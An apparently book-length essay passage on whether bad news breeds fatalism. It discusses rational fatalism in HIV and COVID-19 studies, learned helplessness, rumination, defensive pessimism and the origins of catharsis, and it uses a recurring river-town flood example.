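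Mastroianni and Gilbert explain the perception of moral decline by two biases. People hear mostly bad things about strangers, which makes the present look bad. Bad memories also lose their emotional force faster than good ones, which makes the past look better than it was. Together, these biases make people perceive a decline that has not happened. If this explanation is right, people should see less decline among those they know personally, because they don't hear mostly bad things about them. They should also see less decline in the years before they were born, because they have no memories of that time. Mastroianni and Gilbert tested and confirmed both predictions.

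If everyone becomes slightly ruder, people may stop counting small rudeness as disrespect, and their reports could stay level while behaviour gets worse. But respondents weren't simply grumbling. When pollsters asked about particular groups, 59 per cent said the treatment of African Americans had improved, and half said the same of gay people.

The study is also evidence against the simplest objection to doom narratives, that more bad news always makes people gloomier. Between 1949 and 2019, Americans acquired television, then round-the-clock news, then smartphones, yet the proportion who saw moral decline did not change. Perhaps that proportion was already so high that it had little room to rise, and yes-or-no answers don't show how strongly people hold a belief. Still, people were clearly ready to think things were getting worse long before they could doomscroll. When expectations do change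 quickly, events are often a likelier cause than repeated bad news, as with the Democrats who lost faith in international climate efforts between 2022 and 2026.

Evidence that people are too gloomy about poverty or manners doesn't show that they are too gloomy about catastrophe, because averages can improve while the risk of a rare disaster grows. Suppose the council in the river town does raise the levee. Ordinary floods stop and the yearly repair bill falls to nothing, so every annual report shows an improvement until a flood comes over the top. Meanwhile, families build houses on the low ground behind the levee, which they would never have done before, and a flood that high would now ruin ten times as many people.

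A long run of good years also wouldn't settle how likely that flood is. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 each year, the town has a 98 per cent chance of twenty dry years in a row. If it is 1 in 100, the town still has an 82 per cent chance. Twenty dry years are therefore good evidence about average damage but very weak evidence about the big flood. Falling poverty or child mortality is likewise a very weak reason not to worry about nuclear war. Forecasters have ways of separating questions about averages from questions about rare disasters, but most people don't. Some make the opposite mistake and take a dreadful possibility as proof that everything is getting worse.

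### Getting used to it

Repetition may also dull people's reactions. The participants in Pillai and colleagues' experiment found the repeated headlines more believable, but they also felt less angry about them and judged the misdeeds less unethical. The more often they had seen a headline, the more lenient they were, though each further viewing made less difference. The shift was tiny, from about 81 to 79 on a 100-point scale, and roughly half as large as in laboratory versions of the experiment. Together, the two effects leave people surer that something bad is happening but less bothered by it, which isn't quite the same as being gloomier. In the surveys of environmental anxiety, people who felt more tended to do more. If that link is causal, repetition could reduce engagement by weakening people's feelings, without making them fatalistic.

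Upworthy's headlines drew fewer clicks as the site aged, and the decline was far larger than the effect of any choice of words. Robertson and colleagues think readers may have grown used to the style, but by then other websites were also copying it and competing for the same clicks.

Repeated warnings about climate change may dull people's reactions by boring them. In *Climate change boredom*, Petrescu-Mag, Petrescu and colleagues (2026) surveyed a representative sample of Romanians and found that those who were more bored with the subject were less inclined to act on it. They suggest that hearing similar messages repeatedly tires people out, and that others may switch off to protect themselves from anxiety or helplessness. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey tested neither. The best predictors of boredom included people's beliefs about climate change, their commitment to climate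 goals and their confidence in acting together with others. People who doubt that climate change matters may be bored the first time they hear about it, so some of the boredom may be indifference that existed before the repeated messages.

Other people respond by avoiding the news. The 2025 *Digital News Report*, from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, found that 40 per cent of people across 48 countries and territories sometimes or often avoided the news, up from 29 per cent in 2017. The most common reason they gave was that the news had a bad effect on their mood, and many said the amount of it wore them out. Avoiding the news probably does protect their mood. It also complicates every survey that compares heavy and light consumers of bad news, because some of the light consumers are people whom the news had already upset the most. People who avoid the news also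 miss useful information along with the upsetting stories. In the river town, a resident who gave up the local paper because she couldn't bear another story about flooding would also miss the date of the council's vote on the levee.

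## Can giving up be a reasonable response to a high risk?

Some people drop their precautions because they are bored or worn out, but others have reasons. Kaler and Watkins (2010), in *Asking God about the Date You Will Die*, describe men in rural Malawi who disagreed about whether it was worth changing their behaviour to avoid HIV. Using condoms or resisting desire took a lot of effort, which would be wasted on someone who already had the virus. Some men thought that God or destiny decided who died of AIDS. That is close to the Idle Argument, and Chrysippus's reply, that seeing a doctor can be part of how a patient recovers, would answer it. The reply would not help the men who thought it was too late, because a condom can't protect a man from a virus he already has.

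Economists call the too-late argument rational fatalism. It takes only a little probability to see why it can be valid.

### Why more danger can make caution worth less

Suppose a disease is incurable, people either have it or don't, and every exposure carries the same risk, x. The chance of avoiding infection is 1 − x for one exposure and (1 − x)^n for n exposures, so the chance of catching the disease at some point is P = 1 − (1 − x)^n.

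Now suppose someone faces four exposures and can avoid only one. The other three may already have happened or be accidents that care can't prevent, such as a condom breaking. Avoiding the fourth makes a difference only if it would have passed on the disease and the other three would not. If each exposure has an independent chance x of passing on the disease, the chance of this is x(1 − x)^3.

| Risk per exposure (x) | Chance of escaping the other three | Gain from avoiding the fourth |
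|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.729 | 0.073 |
| 0.25 | 0.422 | 0.105 |
| 0.60 | 0.064 | 0.038 |

As x rises, the fourth exposure becomes more dangerous, but the person also becomes more likely to catch the disease from the other three anyway. Up to 25 per cent, the first effect is larger, so a higher risk is a reason to be more careful. Beyond 25 per cent, avoiding the fourth exposure helps less and less. At 60 per cent, the person has a 94 per cent chance of catching the disease from the other three, and avoiding the fourth reduces their overall risk by about a third as much as it does at 25 per cent.

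Kerwin (2022), in *Scared Straight or Scared to Death?*, gives a general formula for the tipping point. Kerwin treats exposure as something people can have slightly more or less of, and finds that caution starts to lose value when x passes 1 − exp(−1/n). This threshold is 63 per cent for one exposure and 22 per cent for four. (The example above peaks at 25 per cent because it counts only whole exposures.) For a hundred exposures it is about 1 per cent, so people with a long history of exposure can become fatalists at risks that sound quite low.

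The gain from a precaution falls to zero only if the disease is certain, so whether giving up makes sense also depends on how burdensome the precaution is. A person who finds condoms a minor nuisance should go on using them even at a 60 per cent risk. Attitudes to risk matter too. Matthies and Toxvaerd (2022) show in *Rather doomed than uncertain* that when an infection is widespread, people who dislike risk more are readier to expose themselves, and they found the same in a laboratory experiment. The worst result is to be careful and catch the disease anyway, which people who dislike risk can rule out by not being careful.

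The calculation so far considers only a person's own risk. Kerwin extends it to people who know they have HIV and want to protect a partner. If they think the virus passes very easily, they may conclude that their partner must already have it. But that conclusion doesn't apply to a new partner, whom they have not exposed before.

### Telling people in Malawi the true risk

The arithmetic is sound, but people may overestimate the risk. On average, an HIV-positive person passes the virus to a partner in about 1 in 1,000 unprotected sex acts, which is about 10 per cent a year for a couple who have sex about a hundred times. After a year, the partner still has a 90 per cent chance of being uninfected, so caution is nearly as useful as it would be if they were certain to be uninfected.

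But when Kerwin surveyed adults in 70 villages in southern Malawi in 2012, nearly half thought that a single unprotected act with an infected partner was certain to transmit HIV. The only mention of the transmission rate in the country's secondary-school textbooks was a story about a young woman who caught HIV the first time she had sex.

In half of the villages, the interviewers ended by telling people the true risk, 10 per cent a year. One to four months later, they found 1,292 of the 1,503 participants and went through the previous seven days with each of them, counting sex acts. People who had been told the true risk now put it nearly 40 percentage points lower than the others did, both per act and per year. They also had about 11 per cent more sex on average, as one would expect if lower risk makes people less careful.

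Among the tenth of participants with the highest initial estimates, hearing the true figure instead cut sexual activity by 49 per cent, or about 0.8 acts a week. They also became 25 percentage points more likely to say that they had since taken an HIV test. People in this group who had not heard the figure took fewer tests than average. This makes sense, since fatalists who are sure of the result expect to learn nothing from a test, but it means they can miss evidence that they are wrong.

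This is the best evidence of rational fatalism in how people behave, because Kerwin measured what people reported doing instead of what they planned to do. But the top tenth contained only 112 people. Those who heard the true figure went from 1.7 acts a week to 0.9, while those who didn't went from 1.9 to 2.6, so nearly half of the difference comes from an increase among people who were told nothing. Kerwin takes the increase as a further sign of fatalism, but in so small a group it could also be partly chance.

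The participants also can't have been using the formula. The typical person thought that one act with a random partner carried a 40 per cent risk, which puts the tipping point at about two exposures. Participants had been sexually active for 13 years on average, so most of them should have been fatalists if they had used the formula. But only those with estimates above about 80 per cent behaved like fatalists. Kerwin suggests that people use a cruder rule, in which exposure is harmless up to some level and certain to infect beyond it.

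Marriage may also be part of the explanation. The formula treats each sex act as an independent risk, but about four in five participants were married, and repeated sex with a wife who doesn't have the virus adds no risk. Only 43 of the 112 fatalists thought there was any chance that they already had HIV. Kerwin concludes that they were giving up mainly because of future exposures they saw no way to avoid.

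The experiment leaves campaign designers with an awkward choice, because learning the true risk made a few people much more careful and most people slightly less careful. Those few, the fatalists, may matter more than their number suggests, because a small number of very sexually active people account for most of the spread of HIV. However, the fatalists were not having significantly more sex than anyone else when the study began. In *People think it's easy to contract HIV. That's a good thing, right?*, a blog post about an earlier draft, Kerwin defends telling people anyway, because researchers need a compelling reason to withhold facts that people need for their own decisions.

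### Fatalism about COVID-19

In late March 2020, as Britain and parts of the United States went into lockdown, Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues ran an online experiment with 3,610 people in the two countries (*Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, 2020). On average, participants thought that one person with the virus would infect 28 others, while experts' estimates ranged from one to six. Some participants read that studies put the number at two, others that studies put it at five, and a control group read neither. Both statements were true because studies disagreed. The average guess fell to 21 among those who read "two" and 26 among those who read "five".

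Akesson and colleagues then compared the two groups' plans. For each extra person participants thought a patient would infect, they became about 0.5 percentage points less likely to say they would avoid meeting people at high risk. They also became about 0.26 points less likely to say they would wash their hands often if the pandemic lasted another two months. The estimated effect on working from home was also negative, but too uncertain to support a conclusion.

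Akesson and colleagues offer an explanation much like the one for HIV. Let p be the chance of catching the virus while staying at home, perhaps from a trip to the shops, and q the further chance of catching it from friends. Staying at home then lowers the total risk by q(1 − p). That is 21 percentage points if both chances are 30 per cent, 25 points if both are 50 per cent, and only 16 points if both are 80 per cent. If p and q stay equal as they rise, fatalism can set in only if a person who socialises has at least a 75 per cent chance of catching the virus.

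The effect of half a point per person can't hold over the whole distance between people's guesses, which were more than 20 too high, and the correct figure. Of those who read "two", 94 per cent already said that they would avoid people at high risk, against 91 per cent of those who read "five". The first group still believed in an average of 21 infections. Bringing them down to two at half a point each would add about nine points, raising the share who would keep away to an impossible 103 per cent. The estimate also rests on what people said they would do, in a week when nearly everyone gave the responsible answer.

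A more serious problem for the model is that the wrong people became less careful. If people give up once the risk passes a tipping point, higher estimates should make the most alarmed people less careful and everyone else more careful, as in Malawi. Akesson and colleagues checked this by grouping participants by their first guesses. Nearly every group became less careful as its estimates rose. The one exception was handwashing among those who had guessed highest, who should have been the first to give up. None of these differences was statistically significant, because only half of the participants had given a first guess. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out the model, but it doesn't show the pattern that would support it, as Kerwin also notes.

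The fatalistic essay that Hayes and Clerk gave Americans in the same week said that nobody could stop the virus and that two years of distancing was too much to ask, but it didn't tell readers that they were likely to catch the virus whatever they did. Hayes and Clerk think it left people's plans unchanged on average because some readers gave up while others resented the message and became more determined. Their statistical model only just fits this explanation, and none of the personality traits they measured distinguished the two groups.

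Critics of doom narratives worry most about what happens when people raise their estimate of a danger, and none of these studies tested that. Kerwin lowered people's estimates, and on average so did both messages in the other COVID-19 experiment. Kerwin's model applies equally to increases and decreases in perceived risk, but people may respond to the two differently.

An experiment that did raise the risk found more caution. *Manipulating risk of infection and appeal to public benefit increase compliance* (Bjørkheim and Sætrevik, 2022) asked 2,533 Norwegians to imagine that health authorities had told them either of a serious outbreak among people like them or of only a few cases. Those who imagined the serious outbreak were more confident that they would follow the rules, by about a third of a standard deviation. This doesn't contradict rational fatalism, because infection is still far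 from certain in a serious local outbreak, and below the tipping point a higher risk is a reason for more care. It suggests that most warnings leave most people below that point.

Actual behaviour during the pandemic seems to have had little to do with perceived risk. Bjørkheim, Hystad and Sætrevik (2026), in *Relationship between perceived risk and compliance with infection control measures*, surveyed a panel of Norwegians four times between March and November 2020. People who saw a higher risk in one survey followed the rules no more and no less in the next. In principle, a few fatalists could offset a larger number of cautious people and produce an average effect of zero. Kerwin's blog post offers this as a reason why Africans' sexual behaviour seemed to respond so little to HIV. But the average effect would also be zero if people followed the rules out of duty or habit.

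In an earlier Norwegian survey, reported in *Motivational factors were more important than perceived risk or optimism for compliance*, people who thought they were more likely to catch the virus complied very slightly less with the rules. This could be fatalism, but people who break the rules could equally be right that they are more likely to catch it.

### Threats that come in degrees

Kerwin expects rational fatalism wherever people see a condition as all-or-nothing and incurable and can't immediately find out whether they have it. Critics of doom narratives mostly worry about other kinds of threat, and Kerwin's argument applies to some of these better than others.

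Suppose a cottage in the river town stands so close to the bank that a single flood would destroy it for good. Four floods may come, each with probability x, and the council can prevent only one of them. The table above applies unchanged to the cottage's owner. Preventing one flood is worth less to the owner at 60 per cent than at 10, because at 60 per cent one of the other three would almost certainly destroy the cottage anyway. A farmer further along the bank loses one harvest to each flood. Preventing one flood saves her x of a harvest on average, whether or not the other three come. That is a tenth of a harvest at 10 per cent and six tenths at 60 per cent, so for her a higher risk is always a reason to do more.

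A high risk is mostly a poor reason to give up on climate change, because each further tenth of a degree does further damage. It looks like a good reason only to people who treat 1.5 degrees as all or nothing. The case for giving up is much stronger for nuclear war, because a country that has been through one has little left to lose in the next, so preventing one war achieves little if another is certain to follow. But that case depends on the later wars being unavoidable. Governments can lower the risk of every future crisis as well as the present one, and if they do, later ruin is no longer certain and the effort is worthwhile.

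### One person among millions

A man in Zomba who used a condom changed his own chance of catching HIV, but a household that insulates its loft changes the climate by too little to measure. The free-rider problem is that everyone shares the benefit of a common effort whether or not they join in, so a person who considers only their own interests will leave the work to others, however small or large the danger. Rational fatalism therefore can't explain why a selfish person would stop campaigning after hearing too many warnings, because such a person would never have started.

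The small chance that one person's effort will matter could still explain why an unselfish person stops. Vera thinks that a higher levee would cut the chance of a ruinous flood from 95 to 20 per cent. Suppose that 5,000 households live on the flood plain and that campaigning for a few Saturdays raises the chance that the council will act by 1 in 10,000. This lowers the risk to her own house by less than 1 in 13,000, which hardly justifies the effort. But across the whole town, she would save about 0.4 of a household from ruin on average, which is worth a few Saturdays.

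Bad news can make her work on the levee more or less valuable. If she learns that the flood is 99 per cent likely without the levee, her work becomes slightly more valuable. If she learns that the chance would be 85 per cent even with the levee, the value of her work falls from 0.4 of a household to about 0.05, and she may reasonably spend her weekends on something else. Both reports are alarming, but only the second gives her a reason to stop, because it concerns the risk that remains after people act.

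Akesson and colleagues mention an explanation of this kind for their result. Participants who thought the virus extremely infectious may have believed that most people would catch it anyway, so keeping away from others would do little good. In a standard epidemic model, if each patient infects two others, a small reduction in that number lowers the share of people ill at the peak at a rate of about 17 percentage points per unit. If each patient infects 26, the rate is only half a point per unit. The question was about avoiding people at high risk, so many participants may have been thinking of others. Someone who wanted to protect others but believed that each patient infects 26 would have had much less reason to make the effort.

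People do seem somewhat generous, at least in surveys. Bjørkheim and Sætrevik told half of their Norwegian participants that following the advice would make them safer, and the other half that it was important for stopping the outbreak. Pure free riders would have ignored the appeal to stop the outbreak, but it worked better than the appeal to safety. The difference was tiny, about a tenth of a standard deviation, and some participants may have wanted to look good.

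People can also be fatalistic about their own chances without being fatalistic about their society's. Wang (2024), in *The role of collectivism, liberty, COVID fatigue, and fatalism in public support*, surveyed 460 people in China in June 2022, just after the long lockdown in Shanghai, and 450 more that December, as the government was abandoning its zero-COVID policy. People who thought infection and death were hard to avoid were more likely than others to support zero-COVID. Wang had expected them to want the restrictions lifted because they would see fighting the virus as futile. Perhaps people who doubt that they can escape a virus on their own see more reason for the government to stop it.

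## How does a passing feeling of hopelessness become a habit?

The fatalists in Malawi changed their behaviour within a few months of hearing one correct figure. Hopelessness that starts as a mood doesn't rest on a single mistaken figure that can be corrected, but it often passes by itself. Zaremba, Kulesza and colleagues (2022), in *A wise person plants a tree a day before the end*, interviewed 40 people in Poland who described themselves as strongly concerned about climate change. Most said that powerlessness and hopelessness overwhelmed them only temporarily. The paralysing feelings lasted from several hours to several days, though milder resignation tended to return and last for weeks. Psychologists have long tried to explain why hopelessness goes away in some people and persists in others, beginning with studies of dogs.

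### Learned helplessness

In the 1960s Russell Leaf and Bruce Overmier, two graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania, gave dogs 64 electric shocks, each paired with a tone. They later put the dogs in a box where they could end a shock by jumping over a low hurdle. Dogs usually learn this easily, but most of these dogs never did.

In 1967 Martin Seligman and Steven Maier tested whether pain or lack of control made dogs that had been shocked fail to escape later shocks. They used three groups, an arrangement psychologists now call the triadic design. Dogs in the first group could end each shock by pressing a panel. Each dog in the second group was paired with one from the first and received shocks that started and stopped at the same moments as its partner's, whatever it did. The third group got no shocks. Later, the dogs that had no control over their shocks failed to learn to jump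 a hurdle to escape, while the dogs that had control learned as well as those that had never been shocked. Both shocked groups had received the same shocks, so the difference had to come from control.

Maier and Seligman compared the chance that the shock stops if the dog does something with the chance that it stops if the dog does not. The dog has no control if the two chances are equal for every possible action. They proposed that the dogs learned that the chances were equal and expected the same in the next box, so the dogs had little reason to try. Tomas thinks the same way about the levee, since he puts the chance of a flood at 10 per cent whether or not the council acts.

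In the 1970s researchers repeated the design with people, using loud noises and unsolvable anagrams instead of shocks, and found similar failures afterwards. More recently, participants in *The Protective Effects of Perceived Control During Repeated Exposure to Aversive Stimuli* grew passive after a series of events they couldn't influence, and did less to avoid a new unpleasant sound. They started trying again when they got control in another new setting. *The Use of Behavioral Reconsolidation Interference in Depressive Disorders* suggests that people who fail at puzzles for half an hour, as in the anagram version, may be stressed rather than helpless.

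The original theory had trouble explaining why the dogs' helplessness wore off in two or three days, which is odd if they had learned a general lesson about the world. In 2016 Maier and Seligman concluded that they had got the theory backwards. In the revised theory, passivity is the default response to prolonged adversity, and animals learn that they have control. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) sets out the evidence, most of it from rats. Prolonged shock makes a rat passive and fearful without any learning, because it strongly activates serotonin cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small structure in the brainstem. If the rat can end the shock by turning a wheel, its prefrontal cortex detects this and quietens those cells. Without control, the cells stay oversensitive for a few days, about as long as the helplessness lasts.

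The effects of control also last longer than those of defeat. Rats that could stop shocks in adolescence were still protected against the effects of inescapable shocks 56 days later, as adults, whereas the effects of defeat in these experiments fade within days. This makes it harder to explain lasting hopelessness in people as the result of many defeats. Either a person has had too little experience of their actions working, or something keeps renewing the hopelessness.

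### Permanent, pervasive and personal

In 1978 Lyn Abramson, Seligman and John Teasdale proposed that people stay discouraged after a setback because of how they explain it. Suppose the council rejects Vera's petition. One signatory thinks the budget was tight this year. Another thinks that councils never listen, that nobody in power does, and that he was a fool to think he could persuade anyone. In his popular books, Seligman calls explanations like the second one permanent, pervasive and personal. Researchers call such causes stable, global and internal, and they call a person's usual way of explaining events their explanatory style.

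According to the hopelessness theory of depression, which Abramson and two colleagues published in 1989, a gloomy style of explaining events does little harm while things go well. When something bad happens, that style makes the person more likely to become hopeless, and hopelessness is enough to cause a form of depression in which people are, among other things, slow to start doing anything.

Pearson, Heron and colleagues (2015), in *Cognitive styles and future depressed mood in early adulthood*, tested the style with over 3,500 British 18-year-olds. Participants imagined eight setbacks, such as a bad evaluation at work, and rated the causes. The researchers measured their mood then and again about ten months later. After adjusting for the other kinds of explanation, they found that only pervasive ones were associated with low mood at both ages. They dropped the questions about personal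 causes because the answers were too inconsistent. Fewer than half of the participants reported their mood both times, so the researchers estimated many of the missing answers.

Gloomy explanations may also be a symptom of low mood. In Kneebone, Guerrier and colleagues' *A Longitudinal Examination of the Hopelessness Theory of Depression* (2015), more than 380 people with multiple sclerosis answered each of three yearly surveys. Those with a gloomier style of explanation had more depressive symptoms later, but the style no longer predicted these symptoms once the researchers accounted for how depressed people had been at the start. The researchers also found no substantial evidence that the style did more harm to people who had been through more bad events.

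These researchers asked about people's own lives. "Humanity always leaves things too late" is a permanent and pervasive explanation for a failed climate summit, but it isn't especially personal, and people can believe it while thinking well of themselves and their prospects. Pearson and colleagues' result makes it plausible that this explanation would spread from one summit to every other problem, though they did not test that.

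### Going over it again

Rumination, which means going over one's distress and its causes repeatedly without moving towards a solution, could keep renewing hopelessness. The standard questionnaire asks people how often they have thoughts such as "Why do I always react this way?" when they are sad.

*Reflecting on rumination* (Watkins and Roberts, 2020) reviews experiments in which some participants dwell on their feelings and what caused them, while others picture unrelated scenes. Dwelling worsens mood only in people who already feel bad. It also gives them more negative thoughts about the future and makes them less willing to do things they would enjoy. They become worse at solving problems because they are more pessimistic and think in generalities. Yet people who ruminate report that they understand their problems better, which may be one reason they keep doing it.

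Rumination may also make people slower to notice that things have changed. In one task, participants first earned money for recalling bad memories and then, after the rule changed, for recalling good ones. People who ruminated more were slower to switch. If the same happens outside the laboratory, someone who has brooded for months over a council's refusals may be late to notice that the council has changed its mind.

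Panel studies mostly support the idea that rumination leads to depression. Watkins and Roberts cite studies lasting from six weeks to five years. *Associations Between Rumination and the Incidence of First‐Episode Major Depressive Disorder* (2026), a larger study by Guo, Zheng and colleagues, followed 6,985 Chinese first-year students who had never been depressed. Within a year, 2.26 per cent had a first episode. After allowing for depressive symptoms and stressful events at the start, students who scored one standard deviation higher on dwelling on their symptoms had 1.72 times the odds, which would raise a 2 per cent risk to about 3.4 per cent. Brooding, which Watkins and Roberts consider the most harmful kind of rumination, made no difference once the researchers allowed for the other factors. The link with dwelling on symptoms should therefore be treated with caution, because a questionnaire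 about it may partly measure the symptoms themselves.

The evidence conflicts on whether rumination lowers mood over the following hours. Kambara, Namba and colleagues (2024), in *Thought habits and processing modes among Japanese university students*, questioned 92 students eight times a day for a week. Low mood led to rumination at the next reading, but not the reverse. Earlier similar studies had found effects in both directions. Kambara and colleagues point out that students' bouts of rumination may be too short to detect with questions more than an hour apart.

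### The loop

Suppose that Dora, another resident of the river town, asks the council for small things, such as a streetlight or a mended path, and that every request has a one in three chance of being granted. About 30 per cent of residents who make three requests will be refused every time, since (2/3)³ is about 0.30. If Dora is one of them, her hopelessness can then sustain itself.

1. She expects failure. Three refusals out of three is all the evidence she has.
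2. She stops asking. Filling in the form takes an evening, and she thinks it would be wasted.
3. She sees no success. The street stays dark.
4. She expects failure more firmly. Another year has gone by and nothing has improved, so she feels that she was right.

Dora's mistake is in the last step. To know whether asking works, she needs to compare what happens when she asks with what happens when she doesn't. Since she gave up, she has seen only what happens when she doesn't. A neighbour who got a streetlight on his first try may be too hopeful, but he goes on asking, so he will learn from the refusals. Too much hope therefore tends to correct itself more readily than too much gloom, even if nobody is depressed and everybody reasons fairly sensibly from what they have seen.

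Giving up may also strengthen the loop by bringing relief, which makes people more likely to give up again. In Bachem, Tsur and colleagues' *Negative Affect, Fatalism, and Perceived Institutional Betrayal* (2020), a survey during the first wave of COVID-19, more fatalistic people in Switzerland were less afraid of the pandemic. The pattern did not appear in Israel, and a single survey can't show which caused which. Thoughts can also reinforce each other without any new failure. *How do Rumination and Social Problem Solving Intensify Depression?* reports three surveys of Japanese students, four weeks apart, in which rumination and a negative attitude to problems each led to more of the other. Neither led to more conflict with other people, so the two seem to have grown without the students' circumstances getting worse.

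When success depends on many people, expecting failure can cause it. Suppose Vera's petition needs 2,000 signatures and 3,000 residents would sign if they thought it could work. If half of them expect it to fail and don't sign, she gets 1,500 and the council shelves the petition. Each resident who didn't sign can correctly say that one more signature would not have saved it.

### Friends and groups

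People also go over their troubles together. The psychologist Amanda Rose named this co-rumination and defined it as "excessively discussing personal problems" between two people. According to *Problem Talk in Adolescence*, co-ruminating friends rehash the same problems, speculate about them, dwell on how bad they feel and encourage each other to keep talking. Their friendships become closer, but they also have more symptoms of depression and anxiety, both at the time and later. The closeness is an immediate reward, which gives friends a reason to continue even if the talk is making them miserable.

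*Identifying Problem-Talk and Co-rumination in Adolescents' Social Networks* cites evidence that one adolescent's co-rumination (dwelling on problems with a friend) can raise depression and anxiety in their best friend as well. But effects vary widely between people, and some adolescents only benefit. *Co-rumination buffers the link between social anxiety and depressive symptoms* reports that it seems to have protected socially anxious adolescents from depressive symptoms.

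A group could turn hopelessness into a shared identity if its members admired whoever took the darkest view. A member could predict disaster too early without losing much standing, but would look naive for hoping too much. People proud of seeing clearly would then have to give up some of that pride to become more hopeful. This is a reasonable guess, but the evidence for it is indirect.

The closest evidence comes from the Polish interviews. Some interviewees had cut ties with people whose climate views they could not accept, and said they "lived in a bubble" of like-minded people, mostly online or in activist groups. They wanted hope but disapproved of naive hope, and spent extra time checking whether good news was greenwashing, a false claim by a company or government to be green. Checking is sensible, but checking only good news biases people toward pessimism. If someone reads ten hopeful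 reports and ten grim ones, two of each are wrong, and they check only the hopeful ones, they end up believing eight hopeful reports and all ten grim ones.

The interviewees, however, talked about joy and pride at protests, and said that other people's company kept them going when they doubted that their own efforts worked. They did not describe groups in which people competed to be the most pessimistic. What friends or activists talk about may matter more than whether they all agree that things are bad.

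### Is fatalism a habit?

A habit, in psychology, is a tendency, stored in memory, to respond automatically to a particular cue. People acquire it by repeating the response in a stable setting. *Pro-environmental habits* quotes a definition with these elements from the psychologist Bas Verplanken, and most psychologists agree on them, though they disagree over the exact definition. This is narrower than the everyday sense of a habit as anything a person does often. For example, someone who buckles their seat belt when they get into a car, without deciding to, has a habit in the psychological sense.

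According to *Self-Efficacy in Habit Building*, people change their beliefs about what they can do by thinking, whereas they form habits by doing. Fatalism, as a belief, therefore does not fit this account of habit. But a thought can also be a habitual response. In *A habit-goal framework of depressive rumination*, Watkins and Nolen-Hoeksema (2014) argue that people start to ruminate because of a gap between what they want and what they have. If they do so often enough in the same mood or place, they argue, that mood or place comes to trigger rumination even when the original problem is over. An earlier study found evidence that people with a stronger habit of negative thinking were quicker to ruminate when their mood fell, but Kambara and colleagues found no evidence of this among students.

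By analogy, a person who reads a grim headline in bed every night and thinks "what's the point?" may end up having the thought whenever they see such a headline. Experimenters test whether a response is habitual by changing its results. A rat that presses a lever for food out of habit keeps pressing when it no longer affects the food, while a rat that presses in order to get food slows down. A resident who goes on thinking "they'll never build it" while diggers are at work on the levee has something like a habit. The Malawian fatalists were acting on a belief rather than a habit, since many of them acted differently once they learned the true risk. Researchers do not seem to have run a similar test on people who think it is too late for the climate.

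Habit may also limit how much people benefit from acting. Female rats learned to turn the wheel as well as males did, but being able to stop the shock gave them no protection, apparently because they were learning by habit. When Baratta and colleagues got them to use the brain circuits that track whether an action causes a result, being able to stop the shock did protect them. The researchers speculate that people might likewise gain more from noticing that their actions work than from routines. The Polish interviewees similarly reported that their satisfaction with greener choices faded as the choices became routine or as they learned how little difference the choices made.

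### From personal troubles to humanity's future

Almost all the direct evidence concerns people's own lives: noises they couldn't stop, exams and jobs that went badly, their own sadness. Applying it to humanity's future means assuming that people respond to a distant, shared threat in the same way. One difference is that Dora could test her belief by sending another form, whereas marchers can't see what would have happened to the climate without their march, and most climate policies take years or decades to show results. Personal experience will therefore do little to correct either despair or hope, so people have to rely on what they hear about other people's efforts.

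The Polish interviews suggest that hearing about failure can make people hopeless. Participants described losing hope as they learned that emissions kept rising despite everyone's work, at a time when Poland's government was resisting a move away from coal. But losing hope often didn't lead to the next step in the loop, not trying. Some had decided that the planet would probably not be saved but campaigned anyway, because it gave them a sense of purpose or because they would have lost their self-respect by doing nothing. A 51-year-old man said that his bleak view strengthened his will to act.

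Others still had reasons for hope. Young people's protests gave them more hope than climate summits, which they considered empty shows. A 42-year-old woman expected the targets to be missed but thought that "every fraction of the degree on this thermometer counts", the same point Mann makes with his minefield comparison. A 21-year-old man put off despair, saying "There will be time to cry when it is too late to act."

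Interviewees often expressed both hope and hopelessness within an hour or so, so it would be misleading to sort them into those who had given up and those who hadn't. All had volunteered, 10 were climate activists, and another 13 had jobs connected with the environment. Someone who had stopped caring years ago would have had little reason to sign up, so interviews like these are bound to miss many of the people whose hopelessness had become most fixed. The interviews also all took place between March and May 2021, so they don't show what later became of the recurring resignation.

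### Expecting the worst in order to prepare

The loop begins with expecting failure, but some people use that expectation to work harder. In the 1980s the psychologists Julie Norem and Nancy Cantor named this defensive pessimism. Before an exam, a student who has usually done well tells herself that this one will be a disaster, imagines what could go wrong, and then revises for each possibility. When Norem and Cantor's experimenters assured such students that they would do well on a set of puzzles, they did worse than similar students who were not reassured, because their low expectations had been helping them turn anxiety into effort.

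A defensive pessimist and a ruminator may both lie awake thinking about the same exam. The ruminator asks why she always panics, while the defensive pessimist asks what she will do if the essay question is on the one topic she hasn't read. Watkins and Roberts conclude that repeated thinking about problems can help people plan, and that it is harmful when it is abstract and self-judging. For a worried resident of the river town, "Why are people so short-sighted?" is the abstract kind of question, and "Who has a pump?" is the kind that helps with planning.

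Defensive pessimists, unlike fatalists, believe that preparation changes the result, and they usually have past successes to support that belief. Students can also see within weeks whether their revision helped. People who expect a climate disaster or a nuclear war may have no past successes to draw on, and governments control much of the preparation that would help. Defensive pessimism is likely to work best for them on a part of the problem they can rehearse, such as a speech to the council or a plan for getting an elderly neighbour out of a flooded street.

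## Does voicing despair relieve it or deepen it?

Dora, who has stopped asking the council for anything, might feel better if she told somebody how hopeless it all seems. Many people would advise her to, because they think feelings build up when held in and drain away when let out. Relief from expressing an emotion, or from watching others express it, is called catharsis. But friends who co-ruminate, or dwell on their problems together, often end up more depressed, so the advice could also harm Dora. On the whole, experiments suggest that expressing a feeling does little by itself to end it. People seem to gain more from seeing their situation differently or finding something to do about it.

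### From the theatre to the consulting room

The idea of catharsis comes from Aristotle's *Poetics*, written in the fourth century BC. He defined tragedy partly by its effect on an audience, in whom it stirs up pity and fear and so brings about a *katharsis* of such emotions. Greeks used the word for religious purification, for a medical purge and for ordinary cleaning, and Aristotle never explained which he meant. Scholars have argued about it since the Renaissance, as Jonathan Lear (1988) notes in *Katharsis*, though over the past century many came to accept the medical meaning. They can cite a passage in Aristotle's *Politics* where he says that frenzied music works like a medical treatment on people prone to frenzy and leaves them with a pleasant feeling of relief.

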